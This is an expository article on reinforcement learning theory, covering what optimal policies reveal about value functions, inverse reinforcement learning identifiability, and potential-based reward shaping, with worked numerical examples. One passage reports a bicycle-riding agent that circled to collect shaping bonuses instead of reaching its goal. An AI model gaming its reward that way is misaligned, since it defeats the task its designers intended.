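# What an Optimal Policy Does and Does Not Determine About the Value Function

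## Policies, rewards and value functions, and what it means for one to determine another

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. Economists and control engineers study the same problem under other names. All of these fields use policies and value functions. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state of the environment. A value function gives the total reward to expect from each state onwards. Textbooks usually derive the policy from the values, by working out what each option is worth and choosing the best one. Inferring the values from the choices is much less reliable.

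The problem is also fairly old. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the cost it minimises. Machine learning researchers now call the problem inverse reinforcement learning, and economists study a close relative called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields, and one of their examples shows why someone who already knows the behaviour would still want the values. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over the years, so records of what Danes bought do not show what they would buy under a different tax. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated the buyers' preferences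 and used them to compute what would happen at other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

### From reward to action

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state. That probability depends only on the current state and action, not on the history. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action $a$ in each state $s$. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

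A small example is enough for most of what follows. State A has two actions, take and wait. Taking yields a reward of 3 and ends the process. Waiting yields no reward and leads to state B, where the only action yields 4 and ends the process. With γ = ½, the return from taking is 3, and the return from waiting is 0 + ½ × 4 = 2.

Those two returns are action values. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy, while $V(s)$ is the expected return from following the policy from $s$ onwards. $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are these values for an optimal policy, so here $V^*$ is 3 in state A and 4 in state B. The advantage is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which here is 0 for taking and −1 for waiting. The action gap in a state is the difference in $Q^*$ between the best action and the second best, which here is 1. A greedy policy takes an action with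 the highest $Q$ in every state, and a policy that is greedy with respect to $Q^*$ is optimal.

The example is easy because the process ends after two steps at most. Where states can lead back to one another, the value of each depends on the values of the others, and the Bellman optimality equation ties them together:

$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In words: go through the available actions one by one. For each, add the reward it brings now to γ times the average value of the states it may lead to, with every state counting in proportion to its probability. The largest of these sums is the value of the state. (The sum in brackets is $Q^*(s,a)$.)

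There is one such equation per state, with the unknown values on both sides, and together the equations have exactly one solution. The standard proof is that putting any two guesses at the value function through the right-hand side multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. With repetition, all guesses therefore converge to the same function, which is the solution. Reward, dynamics and discount rate thus determine $V^*$ and $Q^*$ completely.

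Reward and dynamics determine $Q^*$, and $Q^*$ determines the greedy policy, but the two steps lose very different amounts of information. Given $Q^*$ and the dynamics, we can recover the reward by rearranging the Bellman equation to subtract the discounted average value of the next state from $Q^*(s,a)$. For waiting in state A, this gives 2 − ½ × 4 = 0, which is the correct reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version. Given the dynamics, $Q^*$ fully determines a reward that depends only on state and action. If the reward may also depend on the next state, $Q^*$ determines only its average over next states.

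Nearly all the loss happens at the other link. Taking the argmax, the action at which $Q^*$ is highest, keeps the identity of the winner and throws away its score, the loser's score and the margin. Change the rewards in the example so that taking yields 300 and the action in state B costs 14:

| | Original reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking in A | 3 | 300 |
| Reward for waiting in A | 0 | 0 |
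| Reward for the action in B | 4 | −14 |
| $Q^*$ of taking and waiting | 3, 2 | 300, −7 |
| $V^*$ of A and B | 3, 4 | 300, −14 |
| Action gap in A | 1 | 307 |
| Optimal action in A | take | take |

All the values have changed, and B, which used to have the higher value, now has a much lower value than the other state, but the optimal policy is the same.

A count shows that something like this has to happen in any environment. With ten states and two actions in each there are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 deterministic policies, whereas $Q^*$ is a list of twenty real numbers. No rule that sorts infinitely many lists into 1,024 boxes can be reversible. Nor does the optimal action respond to small changes, as Cao and colleagues point out. Raise the value of waiting from 2 to 2.99 and the policy stays put; raise it to 3.01 and it flips. (A soft-optimal policy, which gives better actions higher probability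 but every action some, keeps part of what the argmax discards.)

### When one thing determines another

Skalse and colleagues supply a definition of "determines" that doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. Suppose the states, actions, dynamics and discount rate are fixed, and the reward function can be anything. Any object that can be computed from a reward, such as $Q^*$ or the set of optimal policies, then divides the possible rewards into classes, with two rewards in the same class exactly when they produce the same object. Skalse and colleagues call this division the invariance partition of the object. However accurately and for however long someone observes the object, they can learn only which class the true reward belongs to.

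Their paper is about recovering rewards, but the same test works for values because $V^*$ is also computed from a reward. An optimal policy determines $V^*$ if and only if $V^*$ is the same for every reward in the policy's class. Two rewards in the class with different $V^*$ are enough to show that the policy does not determine $V^*$, and the table contains such a pair.

$V^*$ doesn't determine the optimal policy either, even for someone who knows the dynamics. Suppose that taking yields 2, waiting yields 1, and the action in B again yields 4. Then $Q^*$ in A is 2 for taking and 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 for waiting. The value of A is 3 and the value of B is 4, as in the original version, but now the optimal action in A is to wait. Choosing an action from $V^*$ requires looking one step ahead, which takes the rewards as well as the dynamics. $Q^*$ determines both $V^*$ and the optimal policy.

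Skalse and colleagues show that an object computed from another inherits every ambiguity of its source, so ambiguity accumulates along the chain. A recording of an agent's behaviour is a sample from its policy acting in the environment, so if the policy doesn't determine $V^*$, a longer recording won't either.

Often an optimal policy narrows down the value function without determining it completely. If all the value functions consistent with a policy differed only by an added constant, the policy would determine $V^*$ "up to a constant", meaning that it would fix the differences between states but not the overall level. More generally, an observation determines a quantity up to some family of changes when those changes are the only ones it cannot rule out. Most of the positive results in this field take that form.

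Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the task. Either column of the table is enough to choose an action in state A, but deciding how much reward to give up to reach state A requires knowing whether its value is 3 or 300. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between uses of inverse reinforcement learning. An engineer who wants to imitate a demonstrator can use the wrong preferences as long as they help the imitation, while a researcher who wants to know the demonstrator's actual motives needs the right ones. Several different motives may explain the same behavior.

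### Ties

There are often several optimal policies, although we have so far written "the optimal policy" as if there were only one. $Q^*$, $V^*$ and the optimal advantage are unique, but when two actions tie for the highest $Q^*$ in a state, an agent can take either or choose randomly between them without reducing its expected return. Ties are rare when rewards are arbitrary real numbers, but common in games where many moves win.

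One optimal policy carries less information than the full set of optimal actions in each state. Suppose an observer knows only that taking in state A is optimal. This implies only that the value of taking is at least as high as the value of waiting. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with this, since it makes every policy optimal. If the observer knows that taking is the *only* optimal action, then its value must be higher than the value of waiting, which rules out the zero reward. If the full set contains both actions, then the reward for taking equals the reward for waiting plus half the value of B. No single deterministic policy could establish such an exact equality, although the equality would still hold if all the rewards were multiplied by ten.

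Skalse and colleagues therefore state their result for what they call a maximally supportive policy, one that gives every optimal action some positive probability. Such a policy carries the same information about the reward as the full set of optimal actions. They also need to assume that the choice of policy depends on the reward only through which actions are optimal. Otherwise, when two actions tie, someone could encode the entire reward function in the proportion in which the agent mixes them, since that proportion can be any real number between 0 and 1, with infinitely many decimal places. The policy would still be optimal.

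### Three questions inside the word "encode"

Claims that a policy "encodes" a value function can mean at least three things, and the answers come apart.

One meaning of "determine" is that the policy alone fixes the values. The table shows that an optimal policy doesn't do this, and in fact any value function is compatible with a given optimal policy for a suitable reward. Cao and colleagues write of soft-optimal policies that the optimal policy "gives us no direct information about the value function". For ordinary optimal policies, they follow Kalman in saying that an observer can conclude that the chosen actions maximise $Q^*$, but not that they are the only actions that do.

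The claim may instead be that the policy determines the values when combined with other information, and whether that is true depends on what is added. Adding the dynamics is not enough, because the two columns of the table have the same dynamics and optimal policy but different values. Adding both the dynamics and the reward is enough. Fixing the policy removes the maximum from the Bellman equation and leaves a set of linear equations, one per state, with exactly one solution. However, someone with the dynamics, the reward and the discount rate could have solved the original Bellman equation without the policy. Knowing the policy saves them the search for the best actions but adds no information about $V^*$.

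The remaining case is a known reward and unknown dynamics. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) studies a version in which the observer learns the full set of optimal actions for *every* reward of the form $r(s,a)$. Even this does not determine the optimal values. Two different sets of transition probabilities can produce the same optimal actions for all of these rewards. The optimal values under one set are then converted into those under the other by an invertible matrix $L$, which is the same for every such reward and whose rows each sum to one. Batra gives a two-state example with γ = 0.8 in which the rows of $L$ are (1.1, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). If some reward makes the optimal values 10 and 0 under the first set of probabilities, the same reward makes them 11 and 2 under the other. Both sets do give the same advantages, meaning that for any deterministic policy and any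 reward $r(s,a)$, each action is better or worse than the policy's own choice by the same amount under both.

Optimal policies reveal much more when rewards may also depend on the next state, because an experimenter can reward one particular outcome and see whether the agent pursues it. Batra proves that the optimal actions for all such rewards determine the transition probabilities of every action in any state with at least two actions. If every state has at least two actions, the optimal actions therefore determine all of the dynamics, and so also the value function for any reward the observer knows.

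The remaining meaning concerns whether the system that carries out the policy contains a representation of the values. Three different programs could play the little example. One stores the word "take" for state A. Another stores the correct values, 3 and 2, and picks the larger. A third does the same with the wrong values, 103 and 102. No test of their choices in that environment can tell them apart. All three kinds of program are realistic. Rawat and Rust describe imitation methods that learn a decision rule from pairs of states and actions, as one might train a program to label photographs, without assuming that the actions were optimal or estimating what they were worth. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, updates an estimate of $Q^*$ after every step. As in the third program, an estimate that is off by the same constant in every state leads to the same actions as a correct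 one.

The mathematics of partitions does not determine which of the three programs is running. Someone who inspects the second program will find the value 3 in memory, even though the program would have behaved the same way if the true value had been 300.

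## A three-state corridor whose optimal policy fits any value function

We stated without proof in the last section that an optimal policy is compatible with any value function for a suitable reward. A corridor with three states is enough to show why.

The corridor consists of states s1, s2 and s3, followed by an end where the process stops and the value is 0. Each state has two actions. Right moves the agent one state along, and Stay leaves it where it is. The discount rate γ is 0.9, and the only reward is 1, for leaving s3.

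The agent can collect the reward of 1 immediately from s3, so $V^*$ is 1 in that state. The reward comes one step later from s2 and two steps later from s1, so their values are 0.9 and 0.81. Staying once delays the reward by another step, so the action value of Stay is 0.9 times the state's value, or 0.729 in s1, 0.81 in s2 and 0.9 in s3. Right is therefore the only optimal action in every state, with action gaps of 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1.

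Now we pick other values more or less at random, say 5 for s1, −2 for s2 and 40 for s3. We want a reward function that gives these optimal values and keeps Right the only optimal action. We first choose the rewards for Right. In each state, the reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next state must equal the value of the current state. The reward must therefore be 5 − 0.9 × (−2) = 6.8 in s1, −2 − 0.9 × 40 = −38 in s2, and 40 in s3, where the next state is the end.

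Stay must be worse than Right, and any positive margin works, so we use 1. In s1, Stay leads back to s1, so its reward must be 5 − 0.9 × 5 − 1 = −0.5. The same calculation gives −1.2 in s2 and 3 in s3.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen value | 5 | −2 | 40 |
| Reward for Right | 6.8 | −38 | 40 |
| Reward for Stay | −0.5 | −1.2 | 3 |
| $Q^*$ of Right | 6.8 − 1.8 = 5 | −38 + 36 = −2 | 40 |
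| $Q^*$ of Stay | −0.5 + 4.5 = 4 | −1.2 − 1.8 = −3 | 3 + 36 = 39 |
| Action gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the discounted rewards directly gives the same answer. An agent that walks from s1 to the end collects 6.8 − 0.9 × 38 + 0.81 × 40 = 5. An agent that stays forever collects ten times the reward for Stay, which is −5 in s1, −12 in s2 and 30 in s3, always less than it would get by walking on. Leaving s2 is better than staying even though the immediate reward is −38 rather than −1.2, because the 40 collected in s3 one step later adds 36 after discounting, which brings the total to −2.

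### The same construction in any environment

Nothing in this depended on the corridor. Fix the states, the actions, the dynamics and a discount rate below 1. Choose any deterministic policy π, any number $v(s)$ for each state (0 for an end state), and any positive number $g(s,a)$ for each action that π does not take. For the action that π does take, let $g$ be zero. Then define the reward as

$$r(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-g(s,a)$$

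Under this reward, $v$ is the optimal value function, π is the only optimal policy, and $g(s,a)$ is how much worse action $a$ is than the best action in state $s$.

When we substitute $r$ and $v$ into the square brackets of the Bellman optimality equation, the two sums over next states cancel, leaving $v(s)-g(s,a)$. The maximum over actions is $v(s)$, because $g$ is zero for π's action and positive for every other. So $v$ satisfies the equation in every state, and since the equation has only one solution, $v$ is $V^*$. The expression in the brackets is therefore $Q^*(s,a)$, which equals $v(s)$ only for π's action.

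The converse holds too. Take any reward under which π is the only optimal policy, let $v$ be its $V^*$ and $g$ be $V^*-Q^*$, and rearranging the Bellman equation gives the formula back. The formula therefore covers every reward that could explain the policy. In the corridor a reward function is a list of six numbers, and it corresponds to three values and three gaps. Learning that Right is the only optimal action tells us that the three gaps are positive. It doesn't restrict the three values at all. (Cao and colleagues prove the counterpart for soft-optimal policies, where behaviour does reveal the sizes of differences between actions but the values remain just as free.)

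Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning call the set of rewards that could explain a policy the feasible set. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Metelli and colleagues with the first explicit description of it, in 2021, and extends the description to tasks with a fixed number of steps. In such tasks the value of a state can depend on how many steps remain, so *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a formula with a separate value function for each step. Someone building a reward with this formula can choose arbitrary values separately for each step. The formula also includes the transition probabilities, so the reward that produces a given $v$ has to change when those probabilities change. In one of the paper's examples, the same policy, values and gaps need only rewards between −1 and 1 under one set of transition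 probabilities but larger rewards under another.

Cao and colleagues mention a quicker way to find a reward that fits a policy, which is to give the chosen action in each state any positive reward and every other action zero. Read literally, this recipe can fail. In the example from the last section, γ = ½, taking in state A ends the process, and waiting leads to state B, which has a single action. Suppose the observed policy takes in A. The recipe allows a reward of 0.01 for taking and 4 for the action in B. Taking then returns 0.01 and waiting returns ½ × 4 = 2, so the observed policy is not optimal. The formula above avoids this problem because it subtracts the discounted value of the next state from each action's reward.

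### Optimality-preserving transformations

Skalse and colleagues come to the same family of rewards by asking which changes to a reward leave the optimal actions as they were. They call such a change an optimality-preserving transformation. A reward $R_2$ is an optimality-preserving transformation of $R_1$ if there is a function Ψ of states for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

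for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under $R_1$. Here $S'$ is the next state and the expectation is an average over the places where the action may lead.

Ψ is the new optimal value function. Every state has at least one optimal action, so the left side equals Ψ(s) for some action and never exceeds it. Ψ(s) is therefore the maximum over actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation for $R_2$, which again has only one solution. The definition places no other condition on Ψ. In the corridor, Ψ is 5, −2 and 40, and the left side for Stay is below Ψ by the gap of 1. Potential-based shaping, a well-known way of adding bonuses to a reward, is the special case that leaves all the gaps unchanged.

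They prove that a maximally supportive optimal policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. Since such a policy takes every optimal action, the observer can treat any action the agent never takes as strictly worse. Without that condition, the gaps in the construction only have to be zero or more. Setting all the values and gaps to zero then gives the zero reward again, which is the simplest case. If we instead keep the values 5, −2 and 40 and set only the gaps to zero, Right yields the same rewards as before and Stay yields 0.5, −0.2 and 4. Both actions are then optimal in every state, and the optimal values are still 5, −2 and 40.

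Skalse and colleagues say that this looser case doesn't fit their framework, in which every reward belongs to exactly one class. The zero reward, for example, is compatible with both always going Right and always staying. They add that wrongly assuming the condition holds does little harm to someone who only wants to act well. If Right and Stay are tied in s2 and the agent always goes Right, the observer will wrongly conclude that Stay is worse. The observer will then miss an equally good option, but will never mistake a bad action for an optimal one.

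The theorem also needs the assumption from the last section that the agent doesn't encode its reward in the probabilities it gives to tied actions. Skalse and colleagues point out that such an encoding would remove ambiguity in their formal sense even if the observer didn't know the code. The corridor doesn't need this assumption. The gap is 1 in every state, so the optimal policy goes Right with probability 1 and has no tied actions to encode the reward with.

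So far the observer has known the policy in every state, but someone who only watches the agent sees just the states it visits. Suppose s2 had a third action, Left, leading back to s1, and the agent always started in s2. It would go Right and never enter s1, so the observer would not know what it would do there. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in such states is almost unconstrained, except that entering them must not become attractive to the agent. If s1 had a value of 1,000, the reward for going Left from s2 would have to be below −2 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −902. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) includes this situation in its definition of the feasible set, and notes that earlier work used a narrower definition, which assumes that the policy is available everywhere. It also considers demonstrators known to be suboptimal, and finds that many rewards are compatible with their behaviour.

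### Rewards that depend only on the state

The construction relies on giving Right and Stay different rewards in the same state. The first formal treatment of inverse reinforcement learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), did not allow this because it assumed that the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the current state. Under that assumption, it characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

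With that restriction the reward no longer affects the comparison between actions in a state, because every action there earns the same amount. All that differs is where the actions lead. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the resulting condition in three lines. An action chosen by policy π is optimal if and only if

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\quad\text{for every action }a$$

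where $V^\pi$ is the value function of π. In words, the chosen action leads on average to states at least as valuable as any alternative does. These are linear inequalities in the values. For a fixed policy the values are themselves a linear function of the rewards, so the condition can also be written as

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0$$

$P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the transition matrices under the policy and under action $a$. The inverse matrix in the middle converts rewards into values.

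In the corridor Right leads to the next state and Stay to the same one. If Right is the only optimal action, s2 must be worth more than s1, s3 more than s2, and the end more than s3. The end is worth 0, so

$$V(s1)<V(s2)<V(s3)<0$$

Now the policy does rule out some value functions, including 5, −2 and 40. It also rules out the original values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which are in the right order but have the wrong sign. These are ruled out because the original reward, which is 1 for *leaving* s3, breaks the restriction. A state-only reward of 1 in s3 would be given again at every step, so the agent would stay there for ever.

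Many value functions fit this policy. A reward of −1 in every state gives values of −2.71, −1.9 and −1. Rewards of −298.2, −1.91 and −0.1 give values of −300, −2 and −0.1. The agent moves Right in both cases, so its policy determines the order of the states' values but not the gaps between them. The policy alone doesn't determine their sign either. We can infer that the values are negative only because we know the end is worth 0. If the end were a state with an unknown reward of its own, all four values could be positive, and the policy would determine only their order.

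When actions have uncertain results, the inequalities compare average values, so choices can reveal something about the relative sizes of the differences between values. Suppose state X is worth more than state Y, and various other states offer a choice between going to state Z for certain and gambling on X or Y, with the odds differing from state to state. An agent that takes the gamble when the chance of X is 41% but refuses it at 40% must value Z between 40% and 41% of the way from Y to X. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same idea in the 1940s to measure utility from choices between lotteries. Such choices never reveal what Y is worth, or how much more X is worth in units of reward. The inference also depends on the assumption that taking a gamble has no reward of its own.

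That assumption can be wrong, and behaviour sometimes shows it. Imagine two rooms and an agent that always stays in whichever it is in. If staying is the only optimal action in the first room, a state-only reward must make the first room worth more than the second. But staying is also optimal in the second room, which requires the second to be worth at least as much as the first, so no state-only reward fits. A small penalty for walking would explain the behaviour, but it is a reward for an action. The general construction can produce a reward for any deterministic policy, so we learn little from the fact that it fits the one we observe. The state-only assumption is informative because some policies would rule it out.

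### Choosing by margin

Even with the restriction, the zero reward satisfies every one of Ng and Russell's inequalities. They call this problem degeneracy, and to reduce it they look for the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. They compare the policy's action with the next best in each state and maximise the sum of the differences. They keep the rewards within fixed bounds, since otherwise doubling every reward would double the sum, and can add a penalty on large rewards. The result is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classes the approach as inverse optimisation, working back from a solution to the objective it optimises.

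We can solve the corridor by hand if we leave out the penalty, let rewards range from −1 to 1, and assume again that they depend only on the state. The gap in s1 is 0.9 times the difference between the values of s2 and s1, and the gaps in the other states have the same form. The three gaps add up to −0.9 times the value of s1, because the values of s2 and s3 cancel. The method therefore makes the value of s1 as low as possible. It selects a reward of −1 in every state, which gives s1, s2 and s3 values of −2.71, −1.9 and −1.

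If the reward can depend on the action, the same rule with the same bounds selects a reward of 1 for every Right and −1 for every Stay, because this gives the largest total gap. The values are then 2.71, 1.9 and 1. The agent, the corridor and the selection rule are unchanged, but every value changes sign and s1 goes from the lowest value to the highest. Widening the bounds to −100 and 100 multiplies the values in both versions by 100.

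The margin removes the zero reward and produces a definite answer, but that answer depends mostly on the bounds and the form of the reward, which the person running the method chooses. That person also chooses the penalty, and a heavy enough penalty makes the zero reward the solution again.

### What a prior adds

One reasonable objection is that an observer who thinks some rewards more plausible than others can treat the policy as evidence, even if it excludes nothing for certain. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the observer starts with a prior probability distribution over reward functions and updates it on the agent's behaviour.

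Suppose an agent chooses once between two arms of a slot machine, after which the process ends. The observer believes that the arms' values are independent and that each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so each arm has an expected value of ½. If the observer learns that the first arm is better, its expected value rises to ⅔ and the other arm's falls to ⅓. The observer has therefore learned something about both action values from the policy.

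Learning which arm is better gives the observer no information about $V^*$, the larger of the two values. Beforehand, the chance that $V^*$ is below some number $x$ is the chance that both values are below $x$, which is $x^2$. Afterwards it is still $x^2$, because the two arms were interchangeable in the prior. The expected value of $V^*$ is therefore ⅔ both before and after.

This depends on the symmetry. If the second arm's value ranges from 0 to 2 instead, the expected $V^*$ starts at about 1.08. The observer should lower it to ⅔ on learning that the first arm is better, because the second arm's value must then be in the lower half of its range, and raise it to about 1.22 on learning that the second is better.

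In the corridor the effect can be much larger. Suppose the observer thinks the rewards for Right and Stay in s3 are independent and equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. An agent can collect the reward for Stay repeatedly, for a total of up to ten times its size, but it can collect the reward for Right only once, when it leaves. The value of s3 could therefore be as high as 10, and its expected value is about 2.5. If the observer learns that Right is optimal there, the value must equal the reward for Right, which is at most 1 and on average about 0.03. The policy is then strong evidence about $V^*$, because the agent would have stayed if staying had been worth more.

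The objection is right that an optimal policy can carry information about the value function, given a prior. But the only evidence here is that Right is the best action, and once the observer knows that, watching the agent leave s3 another thousand times adds nothing. The value could still be almost anything between −1 and 1, with nearly equal probability. A second observer who started with rewards between −100 and 100 would see the same behaviour and still consider a value of 80 plausible. More data won't bring these two observers to agree, whereas in most statistical problems it gradually overrides the prior.

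## Reward shaping: adding a potential changes every value and no optimal action

In reward shaping, engineers add smaller rewards along the way because an agent may hardly ever receive the true reward during training. They want the combined reward to have the same optimal policy as the true reward alone.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used reward shaping to train an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments, in which the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

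Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. The move into the goal gives a reward of 100, every other move gives −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move before the last, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so a round trip gives 1. The agent can repeat the round trip forever and has no reason to reach the goal.

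Subtracting as much for a step back as the bonus adds for a step forward fixes the problem. The designer numbers the positions 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds to each move's reward the number of the position it reaches minus the number of the position it leaves. A step forward still has a reward of 2, but a step back now has a reward of −4, so a round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

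### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. Take any bounded function Φ of states, which they call a potential, and add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If Φ is 0 wherever the process ends, the new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one, whatever the dynamics. Φ doesn't have to be a good guide to the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which builds potentials with help from a model that processes images and text, relies on this, because the guarantee survives even when the potential is wrong.

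To prove the theorem, follow any path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up the discounted bonuses. The first bonus contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The second, once discounted, contains $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the path never ends, the last term goes to 0 because $\gamma^T$ does. If the path ends, the last potential is 0. In both cases the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the path started but not on what the agent did. The return of every policy from state $s$ therefore falls by $\Phi(s)$. $V^*$ becomes $V^*-\Phi$ and $Q^*$ becomes $Q^*-\Phi$, while advantages and action gaps stay the same because $\Phi$ cancels in the subtraction. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal, since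 the shift is the same for every policy.

Without discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop sum to zero, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this does not hold in general. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two states have potentials of −3 and 0. Moving from the first to the second earns 3, and moving back earns −2.7, or −2.43 after discounting, so the round trip earns 0.57. An agent that starts in the first state and circles forever earns a discounted total of 3. An agent that moves to the second state and stays there also earns 3, all on the first move. One that never leaves the first state earns 0.3 per step, which again comes to 3 after discounting. Any other behaviour from the first state earns the same total, so shaping gives the agent no reason to prefer the loop.

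### Shaping the corridor

In the last section's corridor, $V^*$ was 0.81 in s1, 0.9 in s2 and 1 in s3. Ng and colleagues suggested that $V^*$ might make a good potential, so we set Φ = $V^*$. The reward for Right becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 in s1, and is also 0 in s2 and s3. The reward for Stay becomes 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 in s1, −0.09 in s2 and −0.1 in s3. Every optimal value is therefore zero. The last column of the table uses a different potential, −4.19, 2.9 and −39, which we chose to reproduce the arbitrary values of the last section.

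| In s1, s2, s3 | No shaping | Φ = $V^*$ | Φ = −4.19, 2.9, −39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for Right | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 6.8, −38, 40 |
| Reward for Stay | 0, 0, 0 | −0.081, −0.09, −0.1 | 0.419, −0.29, 3.9 |
| $V^*$ | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, −2, 40 |
| Action gap | 0.081, 0.09, 0.1 | 0.081, 0.09, 0.1 | 0.081, 0.09, 0.1 |

The rewards for Right in the last column are the same as in the earlier construction. Only the rewards for Stay differ, because shaping preserves the original action gaps. So an observer who knew every action gap exactly still could not infer any value from them.

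With Φ = $V^*$, the shaped reward of each action is its optimal advantage. The immediate reward then accounts for all long-term consequences, so an agent that considers only its next reward acts optimally. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), value iteration, which repeatedly puts a guess through the Bellman equation, finishes after one round with this shaping if it starts from zero. But *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who already has $V^*$ has no need to train the agent.

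Ng and colleagues therefore tested rough estimates. In their first experiment, which Klassen describes, the agent had to cross a square grid between opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Since an attempted step brings the agent about 0.8 squares closer, they estimated the value of a square as −d/0.8, where d is the number of horizontal and vertical moves to the goal. On a ten-by-ten grid, for example, the start is 18 moves away and has a potential of −22.5. They compared learning with this potential, with half of it, and with no shaping.

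A second experiment required the agent to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was $-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$, where $n$ is the number of subgoals completed and $t$ is an estimate of the number of steps needed. After two flags, it equals $-t/2$. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate, and they report that such potentials can reduce learning time substantially. None of the potentials had to be exactly right, and the half-sized one in the first grid was deliberately inaccurate.

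### Which other bonuses are safe

People often misstate the second half of the theorem. According to Ng and colleagues, any change to the reward other than adding a potential or positive rescaling "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made". Here "may" means that if a bonus doesn't come from a potential, there is at least one combination of dynamics and reward for which adding it makes the agent choose badly. For other combinations, the bonus can be harmless.

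In the corridor, adding 0.05 to the reward for Stay in s1 leaves Right as the only optimal action there, because the gap was 0.081. But if the reward for leaving s3 is also reduced from 1 to 0.5, walking to the end from s1 is worth only 0.405, while staying in s1 forever earns 0.05 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.5. The same bonus now makes it optimal to stay in s1 permanently. This is also why the optimality-preserving transformations of the last section, which can change the action gaps, form a wider class than shaping, because they have to work for only one reward and one set of dynamics.

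Ng and colleagues proved the necessity half for a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know more. In a maze, they may not know where the walls are, but they know that nobody can jump from one side to the other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that in many cases this knowledge doesn't make more kinds of bonus safe. Suppose the designer has a map of the possible transitions, and the bonus must be safe for every reward and all dynamics that fit the map. Shaping with a bounded potential is still the only option, provided that whenever two next states are possible from a state, different actions could lead to them.

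Jenner and colleagues reach this result by treating $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ as a discounted version of the gradient in calculus. The net climb between two points on a mountain is the same by every route. Similarly, shaping adds the same discounted total to every infinite path from the same start. They also prove the converse, that any bounded reward with this property is a shaping term. For finite paths to receive the same total, they must ​share a start, an end and a number of steps.

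If a bonus adds different totals to two routes of two steps each with the same start and end, it doesn't come from a potential. In the corridor, an agent can get from s1 to s2 in two steps by staying and then going right, or by going right and then staying. The extra 0.05 for Stay in s1 adds 0.05 to the first route and nothing to the second, so it doesn't come from a potential.

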